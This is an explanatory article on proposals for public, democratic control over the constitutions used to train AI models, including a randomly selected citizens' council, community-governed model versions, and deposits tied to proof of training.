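Frazier proposes giving citizens a real decision through a People's AI Constitution Council. Its 100 members would be randomly selected Americans who served for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Federal contracts could then require a company to train its model on one of the three.

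The plan separates means from ends fairly clearly. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models behaved under each constitution and identify risks, while the citizens would choose among the constitutions. No one would get extra votes for expertise. Selecting three constitutions would also leave room for disagreement, since different models could follow different values.

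The council would still depend on AI experts in government and industry, who would write its training material. If companies submitted most of the serious proposals, the citizens would mainly be choosing among company documents. Companies could also pick whichever of the three suited them best, or give up the contracts and keep their own rules, though Frazier thinks few would give up the contracts.

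Random selection could miss small groups too. If 1% of the public shares a concern, a purely random council of 100 has about a 37% chance of including nobody who shares it. Frazier wants the council to be representative, so the organizers could reserve seats for small groups, but they would have to know in advance which groups to include.

### Why companies haven't handed over control

Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for AI companies to share control unless regulators or competitors push them to. Even companies that adopted unusual structures to protect the public interest have come under pressure from large investors and suppliers of computing power to put profit first. Frazier notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions but doubts that today's legislatures could handle the task.

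The public may also be hard to consult. Allen and colleagues point out that opinions shift, that volunteers may not represent everyone else, and that views on polarizing issues are hard to combine into one answer. Technical questions may discourage non-experts, which would leave a small group in control. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, and Frazier writes that the effort failed because of low turnout. Nobody has settled who should have a vote. Users, safety researchers, investors, and people who are affected by a model but never use it could all claim one.

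Different communities could govern their own versions of a model instead of agreeing on a single set of values. Allen and colleagues think this is becoming more realistic because anyone can adapt a capable open model. A religious community and a group of doctors, for example, could each have a model that reflected their values. But each community would need to decide who belonged to it, and members who disagreed with the majority would still have a model that didn't reflect their values. Separate versions also don't help when a model affects people outside the community, for example by helping a user harass someone.

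Finally, voters would need a way to check that the company had obeyed them. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put up a deposit that they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the vote required. Researchers can't yet produce such proofs for the most advanced models. Even a valid proof would show only how the company had trained the model. A model trained to give balanced political answers may still favor one side, so voters would also need independent evaluators to test the model.
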